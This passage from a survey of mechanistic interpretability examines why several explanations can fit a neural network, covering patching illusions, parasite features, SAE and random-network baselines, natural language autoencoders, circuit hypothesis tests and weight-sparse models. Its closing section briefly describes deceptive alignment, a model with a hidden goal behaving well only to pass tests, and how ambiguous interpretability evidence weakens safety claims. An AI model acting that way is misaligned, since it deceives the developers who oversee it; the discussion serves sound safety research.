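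They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the sentence task. DAS gave them a direction in one MLP that seemed to store the order of the names. Copying it from a prompt with the opposite order reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7% on average. But the reduction was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, and copying the whole MLP activation increased the lead by 8%. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after giving the MLP random weights. Copying a direction in the residual stream instead reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a comparable removal.

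Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can include an ignored part. In the three-neuron network, everyone considers the third neuron's direction faithful. When they remove the ignored part from it, copying from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject this direction.

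The original definition of patching requires rescaling the remaining direction to length 1, and the figure of 1.8 depends on skipping that step. With rescaling, the third neuron passes with an output of 5, but so does the supposedly illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and does better than the faithful one. The test fails to separate them either way, because only one combination of the three neurons affects the output. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, since a rotation of the hidden layer exchanges the two roles, but they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

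Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. If a model's confidence in a name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model has lost half its lead over the other name but still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the lost lead because several components often share a signal, and three that each had this much effect would together change the answer.

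The two teams largely agree on the facts about GPT-2. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, IIA was about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, so a researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled in this case. The directions found for factual recall did change answers, but Makelov and colleagues had trained each one on a single pair of facts, which Wu and colleagues consider likely to cause overfitting.

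### Linear maps can still find the wrong algorithm

A newer result is harder to blame on a weak score or a tiny training set. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose a rule that no competent model of English follows, under which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). They still trained a linear map on Pythia-1B whose swaps strongly shifted the verb as the rule predicts, and the effect carried over to a held-out test set.

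This can happen in a network with two numbers, *g* and *n*. Let *g* be 1 for a female subject and −1 for a male one, and let *n* be −1 for a singular subject. The network makes the verb plural if *n* is positive. Suppose a researcher uses *g* and *w* = *n* − 2*g* as the new coordinates. For a sentence about one man, *w* is 1. If the researcher copies *g* = 1 from a sentence about one woman and keeps *w* at 1, then converting back gives *n* = *w* + 2*g* = 3, and the verb becomes plural. The network never uses gender to choose the verb, but changing *g* while holding *w* fixed also changes *n*.

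Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart relative to the steering needed. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Unlike in the three-neuron network, the model may use the separating direction for something else.

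Nobody would believe the absurd rule, but their other example is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, and an interpretability benchmark suggests that language models might do the same. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations failed to locate a carry variable in it, but a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions succeeded. Copying "no carry" from another sum could change the answer from 91 to 81.

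When Sutter and colleagues deleted those two dimensions, however, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model barely needed the supposed carry variable to add, although other components may have compensated for its loss. The geometry also suggested this, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For noun-verb agreement, which the model does perform, the two directions could be perfectly aligned.

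## How much of an explanation comes from the method's own assumptions?

When an inverse problem has several solutions, the data usually still determine part of the answer. Suppose a scanner measures only the total brightness of a two-pixel picture and gets 10. The pictures (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) all fit. Each is (5, 5) plus some multiple of (1, −1), which doesn't change the total. The total therefore determines the (5, 5) part but not the multiple. The changes that leave every measurement the same form the null space of the problem.

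The prior has to supply the null-space part. As Schwab, Antholzer and Haltmeier (2019) explain in *Big in Japan*, classical methods such as Tikhonov regularisation leave it at zero, which gives (5, 5) here. A neural network can instead learn from example images what usually belongs there. If the left pixel was dark in all the training images, the network might return (0, 10), which fits the reading just as well. Schwab and colleagues also let their networks adjust parts of the image that barely affect the readings, where the data provide almost as little guidance.

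### Invented and erased details

A learned prior can produce convincing mistakes. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) examined networks that reconstruct images from too few measurements. An imperceptible change to an image made one MRI network add a detail that a viewer could not easily dismiss as unphysical, and random noise could also produce a false dark area. Another network, which had learned to reconstruct ellipses, washed out a bird and a logo in an image and distorted a nearby ellipse. In a medical scan, such errors could add something that looks like a tumour or remove a real one.

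The instability comes from the null space, or kernel. If two quite different images give almost the same readings, a method that recovers both has to magnify tiny differences in the readings, including those caused by noise. Gottschling and colleagues show that this happens regardless of the network's architecture, and that learned methods can outperform methods with a sparsity prior but become unstable in doing so.

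An explanation of a neural network can include a mechanism that the network lacks, or leave out a real one that doesn't fit the method's prior.

### What each method assumes

LIME assumes that the network is roughly linear near the input. It looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

Σ *w*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + penalty(*g*),

where *f* is the network, the sum runs over altered copies *z* of the input, and *w* gives more weight to copies close to the original. The user chooses how far "close" extends. For the function *x*³ at *x* = 1, with normally distributed copies of standard deviation *s*, the best line has a slope of 3(1 + *s*²). That is 3.03 for *s* = 0.1 but 6 for *s* = 1. The penalty keeps the explanation short, for example by limiting the number of inputs. If a form asks for income twice and the explanation may include only one input, one of the two fields gets all the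 credit.

Feature visualisation depends even more on its prior. To find out what a neuron detects, researchers start from a random image and repeatedly change it to make the neuron more active. Many images activate the neuron equally strongly, and without further constraints the result tends to look like static. Researchers therefore penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or allow only images from a generator trained to imitate photographs. If a neuron responds to fur, such a generator might produce a whole dog, but the legs and tail would come from the generator.

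SAEs mainly assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions. Circuit searches assume that the mechanism is small and that the parts they remove can be given some replacement value. When a language model writes the description of a feature or an activation, its knowledge and writing habits also act as a prior. This prior is hard to write down or turn off, unlike a penalty with an adjustable weight.

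### Explanations of random networks

One way to see how much the method contributes is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that saliency maps, which show attributions as heatmaps, could still look plausible. This can happen when, for example, a pixel's score is its gradient times its brightness. Black pixels then always get zero, so a bright object on a black background stands out whatever the network computes.

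Researchers have since found similar effects with most other kinds of explanation. For example, they have found perfect interchange intervention accuracy in random language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, comparing each trained model with several versions that had random weights. As a further control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

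To score a feature, a language model read passages that activated it and wrote a description. A language model then judged whether the marked tokens in a set of passages fitted that description. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Smaller models had a wider gap between the trained and random versions.

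The SAEs may still have described the random networks correctly. A random network passes on much of the structure in its input, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The description scores didn't reflect this difference. The researchers stress that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs have found something the model learned, but that their result doesn't mean SAEs find nothing in trained models.

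Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version had fixed random directions for its features, and another had fixed random weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, called soft-frozen, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table compares these baselines with ordinary SAEs.

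| Test | SAEs with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding single features for known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines are only partly random, because the soft-frozen SAEs could learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Still, the baselines' high scores show that these tests provide little evidence about whether an SAE's directions are the ones the model uses.

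### Testing against null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Several correlations were statistically significant, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

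The correlations are easier to deal with than the probe. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 30 of 600 unrelated quantities will pass by luck, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons removes such results. The probe's success can be real, because words like "awful" indicate the sentiment and a random network doesn't erase them, but it doesn't show that BERT computed the sentiment.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing the result with null models instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to *B* random networks and calculates

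*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

If the real network is no different from the random ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *B* + 1 networks. With 20 random networks, it has a 1 in 21 chance of coming first, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to get *p* below 0.05. But if even one random network has an equal or higher score, *p* rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 random networks, up to four can score at least as high as the real one and *p* is still just below 0.05.

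The paper applies this test to three probes, with 100 random networks for each. In BERT, probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The initial word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers preserved the initial 45% and slightly improved on it, and by the last layers they were clearly better than the random ones.

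The random networks in the third experiment kept the trained word vectors, so the test measured only what the later layers added. Randomising the word vectors too would have tested something different. Other null models include partly trained networks and networks with a single random block. Whichever null model researchers choose, passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is unique, because two incompatible circuits can both do far better on a trained network than on any random one.

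### Do descriptions of activations reveal anything new?

Some recent methods train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. The describing model's answers may come from its own training instead of the activations. If the activations reveal that the text mentions the United States, it can answer "dollar" to a question about the currency, whether or not the other model encodes that fact.

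Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods on questions of this kind. With Llama-3.1-8B, the better method answered 64% correctly from the activations, and the model did equally well from the text alone. With Ministral-8B, the text alone gave better results, at 68% compared with 61%. They also reconstructed the text from the activations and answered from the reconstruction, which on most tasks worked about as well as describing the activations directly.

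Li and colleagues then trained the target model on facts about invented people with invented attributes. The target learned the facts, but both methods scored 0% on all six attributes. When only the describing model was trained on the facts, the better method from the first experiment gave the correct answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. These answers could not have come from information in the target model.

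This is strong evidence against using these methods to find out what a model knows, at least for models of this size. The descriptions may still contain some information from the activations, which clearly carried information about the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges the problem for models trained to answer free-form questions about activations, and tries to reduce it with better training data and activations from several layers. In one informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), such a model flagged two of three factual errors in another model's account of a film, but asking the other model follow-up questions worked about as well.

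### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder checks its explanation of an activation by reconstructing the activation from the explanation. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one language model turns an activation *h* into a text *z*, and another turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², so the text has to contain information about the original activation.

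The objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The text is readable because both models first learn from summaries written by Claude, and a penalty then discourages the describing model from changing its style too much. The activation constrains the text through the reconstruction, and this starting point supplies whatever the reconstruction leaves open, just as assumptions fill in what the measurements leave open in a scan.

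*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested different starting points for training, using activations from Qwen2.5-7B. When Claude's summaries all ended with a call to destroy Carthage, training soon removed the sentence because it took up space and didn't help the reconstruction. But when the summaries were deliberately false, the final system still explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% after a normal start. A language model judged 99.3% of the system's claims to be false of the text. Even after a normal start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reconstruction training.

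One reason may be that a few correct words account for most of the reconstruction. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system that described only the end of the text explained 67% of the variance. Claims seem to be more plausible for larger models. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible, although the reconstruction was worse, at 61%.

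Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced each specific claim with a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. For a published system on Qwen2.5-7B, it got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That figure is a lower limit, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activations were known to contain.

In experiments with artificial stories, Dingeto also found the opposite problem, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. The describing model and the reconstructing model can develop a private code. For example, if the describing model always wrote "mirror" when the story contained a sword, the reconstructing model would learn to read "mirror" as "sword". When Dingeto substituted a reconstructing model that had never seen these descriptions, the false wording lost most of its effect, while true claims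 kept theirs.

A description can identify an activation without explaining it, as a library shelf mark identifies a book without summarising the plot. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, and an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports it. True descriptions beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. They beat fluent descriptions containing one to four false claims about the same activation only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

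Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge these false details and recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring words. They also check descriptions by other means. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", converted both texts into activations and added the difference to the model. The model switched its rhyme about half the time. But adding a strong "mouse" direction might do this even if the model had no plan to write "rabbit", so the test is better evidence about the direction than about the original description.

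Another case is more convincing because it led to evidence that doesn't depend on the describing model. The descriptions suggested that an early version of the model answered some English questions in Russian because it represented the user as a Russian speaker. Following this lead, the researchers found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

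Researchers can also change the training objective. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reward a description for capturing the whole range of activations compatible with it instead of a single best guess. In three model families, this slowed the growth of false claims during training without making the descriptions less useful.

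### When is a prior justified?

Every science uses priors to choose among explanations that fit, and medical imaging would be much slower without them. A sparsity prior works well for scans because most natural images are sparse in a suitable form, and accuracy is guaranteed under known conditions. By the same reasoning, a prior about neural networks is sound if it matches what training produces.

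Korznikov and colleagues' experiments with artificial data show how much it matters whether an SAE's assumptions match the data. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A similar SAE, which limits the average number of active features across activations instead of the number in each one, recovered only 3 features, although it still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so a researcher could not have used explained variance to tell which prior was better.

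For real networks, some priors have more support than others. Many concepts appear rarely in language, which is a reason to expect sparse features in language models. Heap and colleagues point out that this may not hold for chess, where useful concepts need not be rare. The case for expecting small circuits is weaker, since ordinary training doesn't select the smallest mechanism that works. Even a prior that is right on average can fail in an unusual case, as happened with the bird and the network trained on ellipses.

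### Telling an assumption from a finding

Researchers can check whether a claim is a finding about what the network learned by changing the prior and the network separately. The claim should stay the same under another reasonable prior on the same network, and if it changes, it is an assumption. The claim should also change when they replace the network with a suitable null model, since a claim that still holds for the null model is not a finding about what the network learned.

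In the equation *a* + 2*b* = 2, for instance, both regularisers give the same value for *a* + 2*b*, but whether the first input matters at all is an assumption. SAE features that reappear in almost every run are better candidates for findings than the rest, especially since such features nearly vanish in a GPT-2 with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the word "substring" occurs in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features but only 11% of those of stable ones. The descriptions of stable features more often mention phrases or grammatical roles.

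The rule depends on which priors and null models the researchers try. The usual SAEs are all built on the assumption that activations are sums of directions, so agreement among them can't test that assumption. The right null model also depends on the claim. Even a BERT with random weights has activations that contain information about sentiment. This doesn't refute the claim that a trained BERT's activations contain such information, but it matters for the stronger claim that BERT learned to compute sentiment.

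## Can the problem be made well posed, and does it have to be?

When several explanations fit a network equally well, a researcher can run more tests on the network, allow fewer explanations, report every explanation that fits, or train a different network whose workings are less ambiguous. Each option has drawbacks, and some purposes may not require a unique explanation.

### Asking more questions

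In the two-node network, forcing A to 1 while the input was 0 ruled out the circuit that contained only B. Extra queries help in this way whenever the tied explanations imply different answers to them.

Dropping queries can't break a tie between perfect explanations. If five explanations each answer 100 queries correctly and the researcher drops 40, all five still answer the other 60 correctly. Any explanation whose only mistakes were among the 40 now ties with them.

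This argument doesn't apply when no explanation is perfect. Suppose explanation X gets one of two equally weighted queries right and explanation Y gets only the other one right, so they tie with a risk of 0.5. Dropping the query that X gets wrong makes X the unique best explanation, with a risk of zero, but only because the researcher no longer tests for its mistake.

The main difficulty with richer queries is their number. In a network of 300 components, a researcher can disable one component in 300 ways, two in 44,850 ways and three in about 4.5 million ways, and some backup pathways may show up only when several components are disabled together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes that theorists work out, for each class of explanations, which explanations a standard set of queries cannot distinguish, the smallest set of extra queries that would distinguish them,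 and how much data this would take.

Some interventions also put the network into states it never reaches by itself, as with the dormant neuron in the dispute over subspace patching. The researcher then has to decide whether an explanation should cover such states.

### Allowing fewer explanations

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler or more general one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, bring this practice to interpretability. They begin with a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms for the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. To help researchers choose in such cases, they collect explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, properties that they take to make an explanation more likely to be true. These include:

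- Accuracy, the probability that the explanation assigns to the observations, and fruitfulness, the same probability for observations that the researcher did not have when devising it.
- Co-explanation, which measures how much better the explanation predicts observations together than one by one. Suppose two outputs are each equally likely to be yes or no, and the explanation implies that they always agree. It gives the observed pair a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, a gain of one bit.
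- Simplicity, which can mean few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small edit improves log(accuracy) − complexity. An explanation that someone can patch with an exception after every failure, at little cost in complexity, lacks this virtue.

The measures of simplicity can disagree. In the example with three colours and three shapes, counting active features favours the dictionary of nine combinations, but description length favours the dictionary of six separate colours and shapes. If all combinations are equally common, specifying one takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, with either dictionary. But the dictionary of combinations takes longer to write down, because it has nine directions instead of six.

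According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, measuring simplicity by description length instead of the number of active features solved several problems of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), including non-uniqueness. The explanation is then unique relative to that measure, and they acknowledge that interpretability researchers have not settled on the right one. Identifiable SAEs restrict the allowed explanations differently, by placing conditions on the dictionary and codes.

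Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the compact proofs approach most highly. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed lower limit on the network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a high limit with little computation. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but it takes the most computation and requires no understanding. Nobody yet knows how to get informative limits for much larger models.

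### Why symmetry defeats preferences

No list of virtues is guaranteed to single out one explanation. In the two-node network, any preference that treats the two nodes alike leaves A and B tied. More generally, if swapping two parts changes neither the network nor the queries, an explanation and its swapped version have the same risk, number of parts and length. If one is best under such a preference, so is the other, unless the swap leaves the explanation unchanged, as it does for the circuit with both A and B.

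A researcher can get around this by declaring the difference trivial and reporting "one of two identical copies". Choosing the node with the lower number would also break the tie, but the numbering is arbitrary.

Trained networks probably contain more near copies than exact ones. If copy A passes on the input slightly more accurately than copy B, a preference for accuracy selects A and makes the explanation unique. The explanation may still be unstable, because a little more training could reverse the choice.

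### Reporting every explanation that fits

A researcher can report the whole equivalence class instead of choosing one explanation from it. For the two-node network in normal operation, the researcher would report that either node is enough and that the data fit a circuit with A, B or both. Researchers usually have too little data to find the exact class, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a confidence set, which contains every explanation that the data have not ruled out. If the reading in *a* + 2*b* = 2 could be off by 0.1, the set would be the strip where *a* + 2*b* lies between 1.9 and 2.1.

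A Bayesian researcher would start with a probability for each explanation and update it on the evidence. If the three circuits start with a probability of 1/3 each, those probabilities stay the same however many ordinary inputs the researcher tests, because all three circuits predict the results equally well.

The drawback is that a class can be too large to read, like the 45,702 explanations of the small XOR network. Researchers then have to summarise it, for example by listing the components that appear in all, some or none of its members.

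### Testing circuits

One standard way to build a confidence set is to test each candidate and keep those that the test does not reject. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed suitable tests, though they used them to judge published circuits one at a time. Their three strictest tests ask the following questions:

- Equivalence: are the circuit and the full model about equally likely to do better than the other on a random example?
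- Independence: once the circuit is disabled, is the performance of the rest statistically unrelated to the full model's performance?
- Minimality: does removing any edge of the circuit matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it?

They tested two circuits that other researchers had built into networks on purpose and four that researchers had discovered in trained networks.

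| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming the recipient in a sentence | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Naming a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, and the other discovered circuits come from much smaller networks. The two GPT-2 circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the recipient circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The published later-year circuit was therefore one of many that reproduce the model about equally well.

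Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes if the test finds no significant departure from the ideal, but a test with too few examples can miss a real departure. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. The tests also don't search for rival circuits, so a circuit that passes may not be the only one that does.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

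Another way to work with a whole class is to ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without saying what it is. This avoids choosing between the many algorithms that fit a single network. Sun and Toneva take this approach in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, where they call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

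Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample some. For each of the two networks being compared, they alter components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether the network's activations are closer to those of its altered copy or to those of the other network. They measure closeness by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, the altered copy should be closer only about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is near 1. If the altered copy is always closer, the score is 0.

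They first tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

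They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming a recipient. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results are reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

The method needs a circuit to show which components can be altered safely. If several circuits fit, the score may depend on which one the researcher used. The method also requires limits on the alignment maps, because with unrestricted maps all interpretations would count as equivalent.

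### Training less ambiguous networks

The most ambitious way to make the problem well posed is to change the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

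Sparse weights should remove some ambiguity about features. Rotating a layer's coordinates mixes its weights and usually makes zeros nonzero, so the rotated network would no longer be sparse. Each neuron also has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detected the opening mark, another identified it as single or double, and an attention head then copied that information to the end of the string.

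Gao and colleagues measured the size of the circuits, not whether they were unique. Deleting the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which is some indirect evidence of uniqueness because it suggests that the rest of the network did not contain a complete backup. But some redundancy remained, since they had to merge a few apparently redundant nodes by hand in a circuit that counts brackets.

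Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that the choice of method still matters after sparse training. They trained models to predict the next step in short logical proofs and compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two seemed to share most of their ten highest-scoring attention heads. But the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random instead of by a fixed rule, so much of the apparent agreement had come from that rule. Their models were far less sparse than OpenAI's, where ties may be less common.

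Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, call a single weight interpretable if a short rule describes when it matters. A language model proposes rules such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". A weight passes the test if keeping it only where the rule applies, and setting it to zero elsewhere, recovers at least 75% of the performance that the network loses without the weight. Keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply must also recover at most 25%. On fresh text, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Most weights in the sparse models therefore still lack such a rule, and the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

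### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones, so they do not think anyone will train a frontier model this way. A year later, Barez and colleagues still said it was difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

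Removing weights after training takes much less compute but doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) finds that circuits in image models pruned this way contain fewer weights only because the whole model does. The circuits' share of the model's weights is at least as large after pruning as before.

Studying a sparse model also explains only that model, and the same is true of networks trained to be smooth. To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, and two tasks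 are too few to show that the models work alike in general.

### Is there a fact to get right?

Realists think an explanation should describe what the network really does, and a network performs a definite computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the structures it has learned. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. A program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks up the answer in a table can agree on every output, but neither is an explanatorily faithful account of the other.

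Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is structure to find because networks generalise. A network that handles new cases well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities make short descriptions possible. An equation and a starting position, for example, can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. They accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb instead.

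This means an explanation can be right or wrong, but it doesn't guarantee a unique short explanation. The definite computation is the full sequence of arithmetic steps. Comparing it with a shorter algorithm requires an alignment map, and the choice of allowed maps brings back the ambiguity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its performance.

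Pragmatists judge explanations by whether they help people predict and control the network. On this view, a tie is harmless if the tied explanations agree on everything the user needs to know. Someone who only wants to predict the outputs of the two-node network can use the circuit with A or the circuit with B. But someone who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know about both nodes, because B still produces it when A is disabled.

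### Can several descriptions be right?

Pluralists hold that different purposes need different descriptions, and that several can be correct at once. Classical mechanics is a well-known example. Consider a mass *m* on a spring with stiffness *k*, at position *x* with velocity *v* and momentum *p* = *mv*. The Lagrangian method starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, and the Hamiltonian method from their sum:

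*L* = ½*mv*² − ½*kx*²

*H* = *p*²/(2*m*) + ½*kx*².

Each method has its own rules for deriving the motion, and both give

*m* × acceleration = −*kx*.

Physicists often prefer the Lagrangian method for systems with awkward constraints, such as linked pendulums, and the Hamiltonian method for studying conserved energy or moving on to quantum mechanics. Both methods predict the same motion for the spring, so no experiment on it could favour one over the other.

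Some ties between explanations of networks are like this. If no nonlinear step intervenes, one can describe a layer by an applicant's income and debt or by their sum and difference, and any change to one pair translates exactly into a change to the other. Descriptions at different levels can also be compatible. One may state the task a network performs, another the algorithm it uses, and a third the arithmetic that carries out the algorithm.

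### Do the rivals predict different results?

Unlike the two forms of mechanics, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B predict different outputs when someone forces A to 1, so a pluralist can't accept both as complete descriptions. The two contradictory mechanisms that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention can't both be right either.

The number of explanations therefore matters less than whether they disagree about anything testable. If they predict the same result for every possible test, a realist can treat them as one explanation in different notations, and the pragmatist and the pluralist lose nothing by keeping them all. If their predictions differ on some test, at least one of them is wrong about it. The realist wants to know which, while the pragmatist cares only if the test bears on some use of the network. Researchers are well placed to find out, since they can run almost any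 experiment on a network if they have enough computing power.

The bracket-counting circuit shows why it can be worth testing an explanation beyond the model's current use. On short lists, the model looked as if it counted how deeply the brackets were nested. The circuit suggested that it instead averaged a signal from the open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets would give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100, so the model should fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues confirmed this and found that ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Someone using the model on short lists would have had no practical reason to prefer either account until the lists got longer.

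A user often doesn't need a unique explanation, as long as all the explanations that fit give the same answer to the user's question. For example, every solution of *a* + 2*b* = 2 predicts an output of 4 for the inputs 2 and 4. But for the inputs 1 and 0, the solution (0.4, 0.8) predicts 0.4 and (0, 1) predicts 0. To check whether the answer depends on the choice of explanation, researchers have to look for an explanation that fits equally well but gives a different answer.

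## What does this mean for using interpretability to judge whether an AI is aligned?

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it pursues the goals its developers intended. Developers mostly judge this from behaviour, but a model that behaves well in tests may have the intended goal, or it may have another goal and behave well only to pass. Barez and colleagues list the second case, called deceptive alignment, among the failures that standard behavioural safeguards do not reliably prevent.

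Looking inside a model might show whether it has a hidden goal. But if some explanations that fit the evidence include a hidden goal and others don't, the question is still open. The evidence supports a safety claim only if the claim is true under every explanation that fits. If nine out of ten equally good explanations contain no hidden goal, the model isn't necessarily 90% likely to be safe, because the number of explanations depends partly on how researchers count them. For instance, they could count the same circuit with one harmless neuron added as a separate explanation.

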